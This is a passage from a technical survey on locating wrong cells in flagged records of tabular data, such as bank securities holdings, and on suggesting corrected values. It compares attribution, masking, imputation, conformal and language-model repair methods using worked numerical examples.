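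Their method first standardises each column using measures that outliers hardly affect. It sets aside any cell more than 2.576 standard deviations from the centre of its column, a limit that 1% of values exceed in a normal distribution. It then makes a separate prediction for each cell from every column that has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the cell's own column, and averages these predictions, giving more weight to higher correlations. The average also includes the cell's own value unless the first step set it aside. Averages tend to vary too little, so the method corrects for this and then flags cells that are more than 2.576 standard deviations from their predicted values.

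In the running example, the first step sets aside the 4, so it cannot affect the other predictions. The method then flags only the raw value. A smaller error can be harder to locate. A misreport of 2.5 is just below the limit, so the first step keeps it, and it raises the predictions for the two correct columns. Both correct cells then lie about 3.2 standard deviations from their predictions under the published formulas, and the method flags all three cells. Hiding the worst cell and rescoring would clear the other two.

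Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche used the method on a table of 297 cars and found a Peugeot 107 listed at 210 kg and a Ssangyong Rodius listed as accelerating from 0 to 62 miles per hour in zero seconds. Both values are errors. The Land Rover Defender had no unusual value in any single column, but its combination of values was rare. The BMW i3's very high mileage per gallon was correct, because it is an electric car with a small additional petrol engine. The flags look the same in all these cases, so the reviewer still has to decide which values are wrong and which are correct but rare.

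The method works only on numerical columns with more than a few different values. It skips yes-or-no columns, and it would need another model for currencies and instrument codes. *RobPy* (2024) describes a Python version that can also check a single new record after learning from past data, which suits a reviewer's screen.

### Changing as few cells as possible

Hiding the worst cell and rescoring assumes that one error is more likely than several. Official statisticians have a similar principle, which Ivan Fellegi and David Holt proposed in 1976. When a record breaks their checking rules, called edits, they find the fewest cells that could be changed to make it pass every edit, then fill in the new values in a later step. Agencies can also give columns weights, so that changing a cell in a trusted column counts for more.

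Suppose an edit forbids any two of the three standardised values from differing by more than 1.5. The misreported holding breaks this edit twice, because its raw value of 4 is too far from both other values. Changing the raw value alone fixes both violations, while keeping it would require changing both other cells, so the Fellegi-Holt rule selects the raw value for correction.

Statistical models can count cells in the same way. *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* (2019) treats the record (10, 0, 0, 0) as having one outlying cell and (5, 5, 5, 5) as having four, although both are equally far from the origin. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) describes a method that searches for the shift needed to make a record consistent with the rest. If the search favours shifts in few cells, the method is the statistical counterpart of the Fellegi-Holt rule.

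Counting cells gives the wrong answer when several errors are consistent with each other. If the bank misreports both the raw value and the market value as 4, the correct nominal value of 0 is 9.9 standard deviations from its prediction. Hiding the nominal value leaves two wrong cells that match, so only the correct cell is flagged. The Fellegi-Holt rule selects the same cell. Such errors occur when a bank uses the wrong unit for several amounts at once.

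With only two inconsistent cells, the data cannot show which is wrong. For example, if a table contains only the raw and market values, a record might report 1.5 and −1.5. Neither value is unusual in its own column. But the raw value predicts a market value of 1.35, and the market value predicts a raw value of −1.35, so each is 6.5 standard deviations from its prediction. If either cell is hidden, the other no longer looks suspicious, and changing either one satisfies the edit. A more extreme pair such as (4, 0) gives a hint that the 4 is wrong, because it is a rare value, but very large holdings do exist.

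Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche make the same point with a two-column plot, and conclude that one would have to flag the whole row. They add that further correlated columns can show which cell is suspicious. If the record above also has a nominal value of 1.5, the market value is off by 7.6 standard deviations and the raw value by 3.9. With the market value hidden, the other two values agree closely.

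Readable rules don't remove the ambiguity. Feng's method learns rules that hold for most normal records and explains an anomaly by the rule it breaks. In his example, a water tank's level is above 10 and its pump is running, so by the rule its valve should be open, but it is closed. This explanation is easier to act on than a list of column weights because it names a suspicious cell and gives its expected value. But the record would also satisfy the rule if the pump were off or the level were lower. The rule identifies the valve because that is the column it predicts, which does not prove that the valve reading is wrong.

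### Dividing the anomaly score with Shapley values

To divide a record's anomaly score among its columns, one needs scores for versions of the record in which some columns are absent. Since most detectors cannot score a record with gaps, one fills the absent columns from a baseline, such as an ordinary past record. Let *v*(*C*) be the score when the columns in a set *C* have their reported values and the others have baseline values. With *n* columns, the Shapley value of column *i* is the sum, over every set *C* that does not contain *i*, of

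|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*C* with *i* added) − *v*(*C*)]

where |*C*| is the number of columns in *C*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the columns in *C* come before *i*. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the record's score and the baseline's score.

Take the total squared error of the one-number autoencoder as the score. It is 10.67 for the misreported holding (4, 0, 0) and 0 for any record with three equal values. The baseline then largely determines which columns receive the blame:

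| How one fills absent columns | Raw value | Market value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an average holding, (0, 0, 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From a large holding, (2, 2, 2) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| From a very large holding, (4, 4, 4) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| With likely values given the columns present | 59% | 20% | 20% |

With the baseline (2, 2, 2), adding the raw value first changes the record to (4, 2, 2) and raises the score by 2.67. Adding it last changes (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) and raises the score by 8. Its average contribution over all orders is 5.33, half of the total. With the baseline (4, 4, 4), the raw value matches the baseline, so it gets no blame. All these figures are correct answers to different questions. The third row explains why the record differs from a very large holding, which reviewers rarely want to know.

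In practice, people usually average over a background set of many past records. With a large random sample of holdings, the raw value in this example gets practically all the blame. The last row of the table uses an approach that accounts for correlations between columns. When only the raw value of 4 is present, this approach assumes the other two values are near 3.6, so the record looks ordinary. The anomaly appears when a second column is added, and the columns share the blame. There are other choices too, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares eight Shapley formulations.

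Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for wide tables, because *n* columns have 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a popular framework for approximating them. Its general version, KernelSHAP, scores a sample of these subsets, mostly very small and very large ones, and fits a weighted regression to the results. LIME, a related method, scores random variations of the record and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the variations closest to the original. LIME's explanations can change a lot depending on how closeness is measured, especially in tables with many yes-or-no columns.

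Cagala and colleagues measured how long LIME and KernelSHAP took to explain the 100 highest-scoring records in a table. LIME took about 3.5 minutes and KernelSHAP about 11.4 minutes, or roughly 2 and 7 seconds per record. These times are acceptable for a short list of flagged records, but at the same speed KernelSHAP would take more than a year to explain all 5 million rows of the securities table.

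In the case of the Bundesbank's misreported holding, accuracy was a bigger problem than speed, because SHAP divided the attribution for one wrong value among three correlated columns. Cagala and colleagues expect LIME to have the same difficulty with such columns. The calculations above suggest that this doesn't always happen, and that it depends on the detector and on how one fills in absent values. A reviewer should therefore treat high Shapley values in correlated columns as a sign that the group contains an inconsistency, and then use prediction and masking to look for the wrong cell.

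### Explaining individual reconstruction errors

Shapley values can also explain why an autoencoder expected a different value in a particular cell. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) first select the cells with the largest reconstruction errors, for example those that make up 80% of the total error. For each cell, they calculate how much each of the other columns moved the reconstructed value. They then group these columns by whether they moved it closer to the reported value or further away.

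In their illustration, a 30-year-old man with no known illness receives a large amount of painkillers. The network predicts a smaller amount because of his age, his lack of illness and a prescription five days earlier. A recent car accident supports a larger amount and may make the prescription reasonable. A reviewer can learn more from these factors than from a mark on the drug amount alone.

The method can also help trace errors that have spread. In the running example, the averaging model reconstructs the correct market value of 0 as 1.33. With an average holding as the baseline, the raw value accounts for the whole increase, as it does for the reconstructed nominal value. Both false marks therefore trace back to the raw value, which is the cell that contains the error.

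To test whether the explanations were correct, Antwarg and colleagues created a table with six columns. The fifth column was the sum of the first and second, and the sixth was the sum of the third and fourth. They changed the fifth or sixth value in 5,000 records and built autoencoders by hand that contained these exact relationships. The method explained all but seven of the anomalies as expected. Those seven explanations each lacked one column, and using a larger background set corrected them all.

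This result is of limited use for finding errors, because a correct explanation had to name all three columns in the broken sum even though only one was wrong. The test shows only that the method finds the right relationship. No method could tell which cell was wrong from the three numbers alone.

Antwarg and colleagues also applied SHAP directly to the total reconstruction error. In most cases, the columns with the highest Shapley values also had the largest reconstruction errors. The researchers took this as a sign that SHAP works for autoencoders. Shapley values may therefore add little to the errors the autoencoder already computes if the goal is only to rank suspicious cells.

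One-hot encoding can also split the blame for a single currency cell among dozens of encoded columns. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes RESHAPE, an adaptation of SHAP for networks that check accounting data. It gives explanations for whole attributes, such as the currency, which an auditor can look up in the record. Its developers compared it with other versions of SHAP on fidelity to the model, stability and robustness.

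### Explanations built into the detector

WAND, the detector in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, explains records as it scores them, with no further queries. It examines the table along 1,024 random directions and along each single column. A direction is a weighted combination of columns, such as the raw value minus the market value. For each direction, WAND calculates how far a record lies from the median and counts only the distance beyond what is expected of the most extreme ordinary records. The directions in which a record stands out are its witnesses.

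To explain the score, WAND multiplies three numbers for each witness and column: the strength of the witness, the size of the column's weight in that direction, and the distance between the reported cell and the column's median. It then adds up each column's products over all witnesses. For the misreported holding, the market and nominal values are at their medians, so WAND attributes the score entirely to the raw value.

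The last factor also makes WAND miss errors in cells whose reported value is the median. If the true holding is (4, 4, 4) and the bank reports (0, 4, 4), the wrong cell is at the median, so it gets no blame and the two correct cells get all of it, however many witnesses the record has. WAND can therefore detect this record as an anomaly but will always mark the correct cells instead of the wrong one. Its alternative explanation, which measures how quickly the score would change with each cell, has the same problem because it includes the same factor.

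*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* compares these explanations with SHAP and LIME, applied to the same WAND scores, and with ECOD, a detector that scores each column separately. On artificial data, where the columns involved in each anomaly are known, it measures the chance that an involved column ranks above an uninvolved one, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of these anomalies shift several columns separately, and others break the correlations between columns. On real data, a faithfulness score from −1 to 1 measures how quickly the anomaly score falls as column medians replace the most blamed cells, and how quickly it recovers as the original values are restored.

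| Method | Separate shifts | Broken correlations | Faithfulness | Queries per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, witnesses | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0 |
| WAND, rate of change | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 9,745 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 600 |
| ECOD | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0 |

WAND is the fastest of the methods that explain its score, taking 0.04 milliseconds per explanation compared with 230 for SHAP. Its advantage in accuracy is smaller for broken correlations, where every method did poorly and reviewers most need help. The faithfulness results cover 33 real tables but, as the paper acknowledges, only show whether an explanation agrees with WAND's own score. They may also favour WAND because the test replaces cells with column medians, which WAND's explanations use as reference points.

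### Finding the columns that cause most of the trouble

Some errors come from a faulty process and recur in many records. *Tab-Shapley* (Padala, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to rank columns over the whole table. The method first trains a network to fill in hidden cells, with half of each record hidden. It then hides each cell in turn and measures the prediction error. Within each flagged record, it clusters the cells into a high-error group and a low-error group, and flags those in the high-error group.

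This avoids a fixed threshold. In the running example, the squared errors of the linear predictions are 16 for the raw value and 3.6 for each of the others, so the method would flag only the raw value. But it always divides a flagged record's cells into two groups, even if all of them are slightly unusual and none is wrong.

The Shapley calculation uses only the resulting flags. The players are the columns, and the value of a set of columns is the number of records in which at least one of them has an unflagged cell. Padala and colleagues prove that the Shapley values can be computed without summing over all subsets, by splitting one point per record equally among its unflagged columns. For the misreported holding, the market and nominal values get half a point each and the raw value gets none. Columns with the lowest totals are the most suspicious. The ranking can help a data team find a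 common cause, but it does not show a reviewer which cell of a particular record is wrong.

Padala and colleagues sorted the table so that the most suspicious columns and records came first, then counted the flagged cells in the top left corner. They compared the result with DIFFI, a column ranking based on isolation forests, and with SHAP applied to a model trained on labelled anomalies.

| Table and size of corner | Tab-Shapley | DIFFI | SHAP with labels |
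|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions, 6 × 6 | 17 | 10 | 26 |
| Network intrusions, 12 × 12 | 46 | 31 | 70 |
| Forest cover, 6 × 6 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Forest cover, 12 × 12 | 22 | 14 | 12 |

Neither table has labels for wrong cells, so the counts are of cells that the same network had flagged. They measure how well each ranking gathers the flags in one place, not whether the flags are correct. On 12 other tables with labelled cells, Tab-Shapley generally beat DIFFI in the smallest corner, but SHAP with labels was often ahead in larger ones. An institution with a good record of past errors may therefore do better by training on them than by using the unsupervised ranking.

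## Estimating the value that should have been reported

Once a reviewer knows which cell looks wrong, the next question is what belongs in it. Reviewers' screens often answer with one number, the expected value. At least four calculations go by that name, and they can give very different answers for the same cell. For the raw value of the misreported holding (4, 0, 0), where the truth is 0, they suggest:

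| Calculation | What it depends on | Suggested raw value |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt value | All three reported cells, including the wrong one | 1.33 |
| Masked prediction | The market and nominal values | 0, with a standard deviation of 0.38 |
| Donor value | One past record with similar market and nominal values | Within 0.38 of 0 about two times in three |
| Counterfactual | The reported record and a rule that it must pass | 1.5 |

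### Rebuilt values and masked predictions

The Bundesbank dashboard shows the rebuilt value as the expected value. For a categorical field, Sattarov and colleagues display the category with the highest probability. The network computes the rebuilt value from the whole record, including the wrong cell, so the error affects the suggested correction. With the averaging model, a third of any misreport remains in the rebuilt value, so the suggestion is worst for the largest errors: a raw value of 4 gives 1.33, and a raw value of 40 gives 13.3.

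A denoising autoencoder should leak less if the damage in its training resembled the real errors. On the credit-card table, where the damage did resemble the errors, the network's suggested categories had an average error of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for a baseline that used only how common each category is. On the Bundesbank's fund holdings, which contain real errors, the network's suggested categories were worse than the baseline's, with an average error of 0.74 compared with 0.54.

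A masked prediction uses only the other cells, so the suspicious value does not affect it. For the misreported holding, the prediction is 0 whether the bank reports 4 or 40. The prediction is misleading when one of the visible cells is also wrong, when someone hides the wrong cell, or when the record is a true exception to the usual relationship between the columns.

Eduardo and colleagues point out that repair is harder than filling in missing data, because nobody knows in advance which cells need replacing. In their tests, the robust autoencoder repaired numbers better than separate networks that each predicted one column from the others, but it was slightly worse on categories. The autoencoder based its repairs on the whole record, including the erroneous cells. In the extension, the researchers first replaced suspicious cells with column averages, then ran the record through the network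 five times while keeping the other cells fixed.

The averaging model shows why one pass isn't enough. Suppose the true holding is (2, 2, 2) and the bank reports (9, 2, 2). The ordinary rebuilt raw value is 4.33. If we replace the 9 with the column average of 0, the model rebuilds the raw value as 1.33. Putting 1.33 back into the record gives 1.78, and the next three rounds give 1.93, 1.98 and 1.99. Each round removes two thirds of the remaining distance to 2. Eduardo and colleagues used the same principle but drew random values from the model's distributions instead of using averages. Repairs improved mainly in tables with few wrong cells.

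### Copying a value from a similar record

Statistics offices often fill in a missing survey value by copying it from a similar record that passed their checks. They call that record the donor, and the method donor imputation or hot-deck imputation. To choose a donor, they compare records on the columns they trust and take either the closest match or a random one from the closest few.

A donor value is one that somebody reported, so it cannot be a meaningless average. If several cells are wrong, copying them all from one donor also keeps them consistent with each other. Separate predictions for a currency and a country might each be sensible but form a pair that never occurs.

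The disadvantage is noise, because even a perfectly matched donor has its own deviation from the usual raw value, and so does the holding under review. In the running example, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the masked prediction.

The matching must also exclude the suspicious cell. The ordinary holding (0, 0, 0) is 4 units away from the flagged record (4, 0, 0), while the larger holding (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) is 3.27 away. A search over all three columns therefore returns the larger holding, and the raw value copied from it is too high for the same reason as the rebuilt one.

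Whether the table contains a suitable donor depends on the column. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested Baran, a program that learns corrections from a table and a few labelled examples. One of their tables describes 45 hospitals in 1,000 rows, so each hospital appears many times. Baran's F1 score for repairing names, addresses and similar cells was about 0.3 when it had only 20 rows from different hospitals at a time, and above 0.9 when it had the whole table. In a table of 1,000 different films, having the whole table raised the score only from 0 to about 0.26, because a film's identifier usually appears nowhere else. Baran was given the positions of the errors in both cases.

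In a table of holdings, last month's record for the same security is probably a good donor for its currency or instrument code, which rarely change, but is less useful for its market value. If the bank has made the same mistake every month, the donor contains the mistake too.

### The smallest change that would make a record pass

A counterfactual is an altered version of a record that the detector or rule would no longer flag. The previous section used a rule that no two of the three standardised values may differ by more than 1.5. If only the raw value may change, any value from −1.5 to 1.5 passes. The counterfactual uses 1.5 because that is the smallest change from the error. It shows the reviewer how far the value is from being acceptable, not what the bank should have reported.

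The answer also depends on how one measures the change. Lowering the raw value from 4 to 1.5 moves the record 2.5 units. Changing the whole record to (2.33, 0.83, 0.83) also satisfies the rule and moves it only 2.04 units in total, but alters two correct cells. A counterfactual for a reviewer should therefore first change as few cells as possible, and then minimise distance.

Passing a check is weak evidence that a value is right. *TableVision* (2026), which deals with historical tables, analyses filling in an unreadable number so that its column adds up to the printed total. The result always passes the check, so the sum can no longer reveal errors in the other figures, and the filled-in number is wrong whenever those errors do not cancel out. Suppose a column has ten numbers, one of them unreadable, and the nine others and the total each have a 1% chance of being wrong. By the paper's formulas,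 the filled-in number is then wrong between 8% and 10% of the time.

Categories have no natural distance, so a counterfactual search needs another way to choose replacements. Datta, Chen and Ramakrishnan (2022), in *Framing Algorithmic Recourse for Anomaly Detection*, developed a method called CARAT for shipping records made up entirely of categories, such as ports, companies and product codes. It works in four steps:

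1. A neural network estimates how likely each value is, given the rest of the record.
2. CARAT selects the values with a likelihood below 0.5, or the least likely one if there are none.
3. For each selected cell, it looks for replacements that are closely associated with the record's other values, for example products associated with this shipper. An analyst specifies in advance which columns are related.
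4. It combines the replacements, scores the resulting records with the anomaly detector, and keeps the least anomalous ones.

Datta and colleagues tested CARAT on artificial anomalies in five tables of imports and exports. They compared it with an exhaustive search that tries every possible value in one column at a time and keeps the records with the best scores. The exhaustive search always found records that the detector ranked as less anomalous than the original, while CARAT did so in 84% to 98% of cases. But the values CARAT inserted occurred together with the rest of the record about two to six times as often as those from the exhaustive search, so its records more closely resembled real shipments.

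In one case, the detector flagged a shipment with customs code 7211, a type of steel product that neither the buyer nor the shipper had traded before. CARAT suggested codes for similar steel products, including 7210, 7219 and 7225, and the buyer had imported goods under two of these. A reviewer who suspects a typing error would find these codes useful as candidates, but nothing in the case shows that 7211 was wrong. Datta and colleagues present the results as advice to a trader on how to avoid future flags, which would help a trader who is committing fraud to hide it.

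### Ranges and ranked candidates

Most prediction models estimate an average, which can be a value that hardly ever occurs. Suppose holdings with average market and nominal values come in two currencies. Half have a raw value near −1 and half near 1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average raw value is 0, which is five standard deviations from the centre of either group, so a record would still be wrong after a reviewer replaced its wrong value with 0.

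Li and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection using Quantile Regression Forests*, criticise earlier detectors for treating this kind of average as the normal value. Their method instead estimates conditional quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value that 5% of comparable records fall below. The method uses a quantile regression forest, a collection of decision trees that group similar past records. The forest keeps the individual values in the groups a new record falls into and computes the quantiles from them, whereas an ordinary forest averages those values.

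For the two currencies, the quantiles are:

| Quantile | 5% | 25% | 45% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | −1.26 | −1.00 | −0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

The jump between the 45% and 55% quantiles reveals a gap around 0. A reviewer who sees only the 5% and 95% quantiles would think 0 is a typical value. Li and van Leeuwen draw the whole estimated distribution and mark the reported value on it, so reviewers can see such gaps without a table of numbers.

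Their method divides columns into contextual and behavioural ones. Contextual columns, such as location and season in weather data, define which records are comparable. The method checks the behavioural columns, such as temperature and rain. Because it predicts these only from contextual columns, an error in one behavioural value cannot distort the expected value of another. In the running example, however, if all three amounts are behavioural, the market and nominal values no longer help to predict the raw value, and its range becomes much wider.

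Conformal prediction produces ranges with a chosen error rate. The model predicts a column in past records it was not trained on, and one finds the distance that, say, 99.9% of the errors stay within. The range for a new cell is its prediction plus or minus that distance. In the running example, assuming normally distributed errors, the range for the raw value is −1.26 to 1.26, so 4 is outside it. For a category, the result is a set of possible values. The error rate is an average over all records, and it holds only if the new records resemble the past ones.

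*CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to clean tables automatically. It keeps any value inside the predicted range and replaces any value outside it with the model's single best prediction. In tests with artificial errors and a confidence level of 99.9%, it detected about 65% of the wrong cells and flagged just under 0.7% of the correct ones. One might expect it to flag only 0.1% of correct cells, but the rate may have been higher because the other cells used for the predictions also contained errors.

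Even this low rate matters when errors are rare. In a table of 10,000 cells with 100 errors, the tool would replace about 65 wrong values and about 65 correct ones. Cleaning still improved a later prediction model's performance by 0.7% to 3.5%, but a reviewer is responsible for each record. Showing the range and leaving the decision to the reviewer would avoid most of the damage.

For categories, a short ranked list shows the reviewer which other values are plausible. If a model gives euro a probability of 0.48 and pounds sterling 0.45, showing only "euro" hides how uncertain the choice is. The reviewer may be able to choose between the two currencies using the fund's name or an earlier report.

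### Language models that propose repairs

Language models can suggest corrections using facts that are not in the table. Yang and colleagues tested how much eight models depend on such facts. They copied public tables with known errors, covering hospitals, films and beers, and replaced the real names with invented ones, keeping the errors in the same cells.

In 190 rows of the film table, the year column contains three consecutive years instead of one. The middle year is correct in 88% of these rows. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the correct year for 91% of the real films. When the films had invented names made of English words, it was right only 18% of the time and mostly picked the first year, although the three candidate years were the same. The other three commercial models showed a similar decline. The models' good results on real films evidently came largely from recognising the films.

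The models remained much better at finding errors than at correcting them. When hospitals had names made of meaningless syllables, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 score on names, addresses and similar cells was 0.73 for detection and 0.16 for repair. With the real names, the scores were 1.0 and 0.88. A bank's confidential table is likely to contain many names that a model has never seen, so results from familiar public tables may greatly overstate how well the model would repair it.

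Knowledge from outside the table can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues gave well-known films a different director and asked the models to clean the table. With the standard instructions, the commercial models changed 68% to 100% of these directors to the real ones. Explicit instructions to rely on the table reduced this to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. In a securities table, a model might change a correct but recent company name or rating back to the one it learned in training.

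Alternatively, the language model can write a cleaning program, as in *TabClean* (2026). A reviewer can read the program, and it treats the same error the same way in every row. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, TabClean worked on whole tables and kept its high scores on the hospital and beer data after the names changed. It could use repeated records and formatting patterns, which do not depend on recognising a name.

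Many repair results also come from an easier task than the one a reviewer faces. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026), for example, assumes that a perfect detector has already located the errors. In practice, if the detector flags the wrong cell, the repair method suggests a replacement for a correct value.

Tabular foundation models may suit masked prediction better because they train on many tables in advance and can then predict a column in a new one without separate training. The usual approach needs a model for every column, so this would save considerable work. There is little evidence yet on how well they repair cells. *Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images* (2025) recommends including two of them, TabPFN and CARTE, in future comparisons, but reports no results for them.

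### When to suggest no value

Yang and colleagues sort errors by how much information about the right answer remains. The same distinction can determine what a screen should show.

Some errors can be reversed with a known conversion. If a bank reports an amount of 250 and the model's expected value is about 240,000, the bank probably reported in thousands. The expected value helps to identify the mistake, but the correction should keep the digits that the bank reported, so the right suggestion is 250,000 rather than 240,000.

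Other errors leave a few candidates, as with the three years, and the screen should show them in a ranked list. In the remaining cases, the record does not contain the answer, so the screen should leave the suggestion blank. For example, no model can work out a randomly assigned identifier from the rest of a row.

Even an obvious unit conversion can give the wrong value. The film table gives 105 durations in hours and minutes, while the correct version uses only minutes. Converting them produced the correct value in 50 cases. The other 55 were wrong because the two websites behind the data listed different lengths for those films.

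A blank is also better when the model's range is too wide to help, when two cells contradict each other and either could be wrong, or when past suggestions for the column did no better than its most common value. The screen should show the reason so that the reviewer does not mistake the blank for a software fault.

### What to do with the flagged value

A suggestion is only one input to the decision. The five outcomes that Manoj and colleagues allow for a flagged value in their crystal database translate readily to securities holdings:

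| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Something explains the flag | The fund's accounts confirm a very large holding |
| Repair | Someone has identified the error and verified the correction | The bank confirms that it reported in thousands |
| Hold | The evidence does not settle the matter | Two amounts conflict and the bank has not replied |
| Down-weight | Someone must use the value before a review | A monthly statistic is due the next day |
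| Reject | The value breaks a hard rule | The currency code does not exist |

Their rule for repairing unit errors is strict. It compares a value with at least two other reports of the same quantity. If the value is far from the median and differs from it by a factor close to a power of ten, the software proposes to shift the decimal point. "Close" means within 0.12 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so for a shift of one place, the value must be about 7.6 to 13.2 times larger or smaller than the median. In a simulated database with known errors, 92% of these repairs came close to the true value. The other 8% were different errors that happened to be near a power of ten, so a proposed repair can still be wrong.

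Physical laws can support a repair even when there is only one report. For a crystal of potassium niobate, two other reported constants implied that a coefficient should be about 103, but the database contained 10.73 because the source had used a unit ten times as large. Accounting identities could similarly support repairs to holdings data, for example if the number of shares times the price should equal the market value.

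Down-weighting makes a suspicious value count for less in later calculations. Manoj and colleagues divide its weight by the square of its suspicion score, so a value with twice the score needed for a flag gets a quarter of the normal weight. In the simulation, 15% of the records were wrong, and training a model on all the records raised its average error from 0.132 to 0.175. Cleaning reduced the error to 0.136. Down-weighting combined with decimal-point repairs reduced it nearly as much, to 0.140, without removing any rare but correct values.

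In the latest run on real papers, the software extracted 816 values. It accepted 414, held 215 and rejected 187, and gave a reason for each value it held or rejected. Not all of these 402 values were errors. For example, 137 of the rejected values described properties outside the database's scope, and some held values merely had unusual labels.

Accepted values were not reliable either. Manoj and colleagues compared 112 accepted values from three papers with their own hand-compiled reference set and found 30 defective. Eleven of the 30 were correct numbers with the wrong label, so replacing the number would not fix them. Additional checks that needed no reference data, mostly rules about crystal symmetry, caught 21 of the 30. The three papers were unusually difficult, and one was a scan, so the share of defects is probably lower in other papers.

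## Choosing which past records to show

A reviewer may take the past records shown beside a flagged one as examples of correct reporting, but past records contain errors too. In the crystal database, more than a quarter of the accepted values that Manoj and colleagues checked were defective. Designers of a screen therefore have to decide which records are eligible before deciding which are similar.

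### Which records are eligible

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a tool for fraud analysts at Rabobank, a large Dutch bank. For each alert, the tool finds similar past transactions and shows which of them were fraud. It searches only cases whose outcome the bank already knew when it trained its model. Where many outcomes stay unknown, as in money laundering, Weerts and colleagues suggest including unverified cases but showing them in a different colour.

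The past records of a data-quality team fall into similar groups:

| Group | What a similar record can show | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verified clean | Which values normally go together | The group may be small and out of date |
| Confirmed error | What caused a similar oddity, and the correct value | The resemblance may be a coincidence |
| Unchecked | What banks commonly report | The record may contain the same error |

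"Verified" can mean that a person confirmed the record, or only that it passed some rules. Statistics Canada's *Donor Imputation* documents a program called Banff, which fills in values by copying them from other records, called donors. It accepts any record as a donor if the record passes all the rules and needs no new values. Users can also exclude records with imputed values, and values that are correct but too unusual to copy into other records. A reviewer's screen should also exclude records with imputed values, because showing them only repeats earlier guesses. It should keep the unusual values, since a rare value that somebody has confirmed may be the best reason to dismiss an alert.

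For confirmed errors, the team needs to keep both the reported and the corrected version. The search should use the reported version, because nobody has corrected the flagged record yet. The screen should show both versions.

### How a wrong cell distorts the search

Sattarov and colleagues choose the five neighbours on their dashboard by comparing compressed records. This takes little computation, but the wrong cell affects the compressed record. In the running example, the compressed record is the average of the three columns. The misreported holding (4, 0, 0) therefore has the same compressed value as (1.33, 1.33, 1.33), and its neighbours are records close to the latter. Their raw values suggest that about 1.33 is normal, although the true value is 0.

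Other distance measures fail in different ways. The table below gives the distance from (4, 0, 0) to four past records. Three are correct holdings of different sizes, and the fourth is an old misreport in which the bank reported a raw value of 7 for a true holding of (3, 3, 3). Distances are comparable only within a row.

| What the search compares | (0, 0, 0) | (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) | (4, 4, 4) | (7, 3, 3) |
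|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three columns | 4.00 | 3.27 | 5.66 | 5.20 |
| Compressed records | 1.33 | 0 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| Columns weighted by this record's Shapley values | 4.00 | 2.67 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Shapley values | 10.67 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 9.80 |
| Reconstruction errors | 3.27 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 0 |
| All columns except the flagged one | 0 | 1.89 | 5.66 | 4.24 |

Weighting the columns by importance gives the worst result here. With an average holding as the baseline, the anomaly is attributed entirely to the raw value, so the raw value also gets all the weight. The search then returns the very large holding, where a raw value of 4 is normal, and the reviewer may wrongly accept the 4.

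Hiding the flagged cell gives it no weight in the search, which then returns holdings that resemble the true one. Five such neighbours would typically have raw values between about −0.45 and 0.45.

An explanation vector describes how a record is odd, using one number per column. Shapley values and reconstruction errors are two kinds. Under both, the three correct holdings are equally far from the flagged record because they contain no anomaly to explain, and only the old misreport is closer. Explanation vectors are therefore useless for finding a normal raw value but good for finding a precedent. To find both, a screen could search clean records with the flagged cell hidden, and search past alerts using explanation vectors.

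To combine masking with compressed records, the hidden cell has to be filled before the record is encoded. Suppose the true holding is (2, 2, 2) and the bank misreports the raw value. Filling the cell with the masked prediction of 1.89 gives a compressed value of 1.96, close to the correct 2, while the column average would again give a value that is too low.

Masking works only if the right cell is flagged. Hiding the market value of (4, 0, 0) instead of the raw value makes (2, 2, 2) the closest match among holdings with three equal values, at a distance of 2.83. Showing the distance would warn the reviewer that even the closest record fits badly. Neither the neighbours nor a masked prediction can show whether the reported 4 is an error or a rare but correct value.

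Statistics offices have dealt with the same problem when choosing donors. Banff selects its matching columns partly by which fields need new values. It converts these columns to ranks and picks the donor whose largest rank difference in any column is smallest. Ranks also limit the effect of a wrong cell that stays in the search. For normally distributed columns, the best match among holdings with the same value in all three columns would be (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), and this would not change if the bank reported 40 instead of 4.

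Istat's *CANCEIS (CANadian Census Edit and Imputation System)* describes a Canadian census program that doesn't need suspicious cells flagged in advance. When a household fails its checks, the program finds the closest donors and then changes the household's record as little as possible. This is safer for records with many independent columns than for records with three correlated amounts, where one wrong value has much more influence on the search.

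Compression can also discard the feature that makes a record unusual. Su, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data*, tested this on measurements of gene activity, where each record describes one biological cell. They ranked the records by anomaly score twice, once using selected original columns and once using components from a linear compression. Recovering the top 5% of anomalies in the first ranking required going through 51% to 94% of the second, depending on the dataset. Recovering the top 5% in the second required going through 19% to 67% of the first. They did not test searches for similar records, but a search on the same components would lack the same information.

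### The neighbours on the Bundesbank dashboard

The printed credit-card example shows how loosely the closest records can resemble the flagged one.

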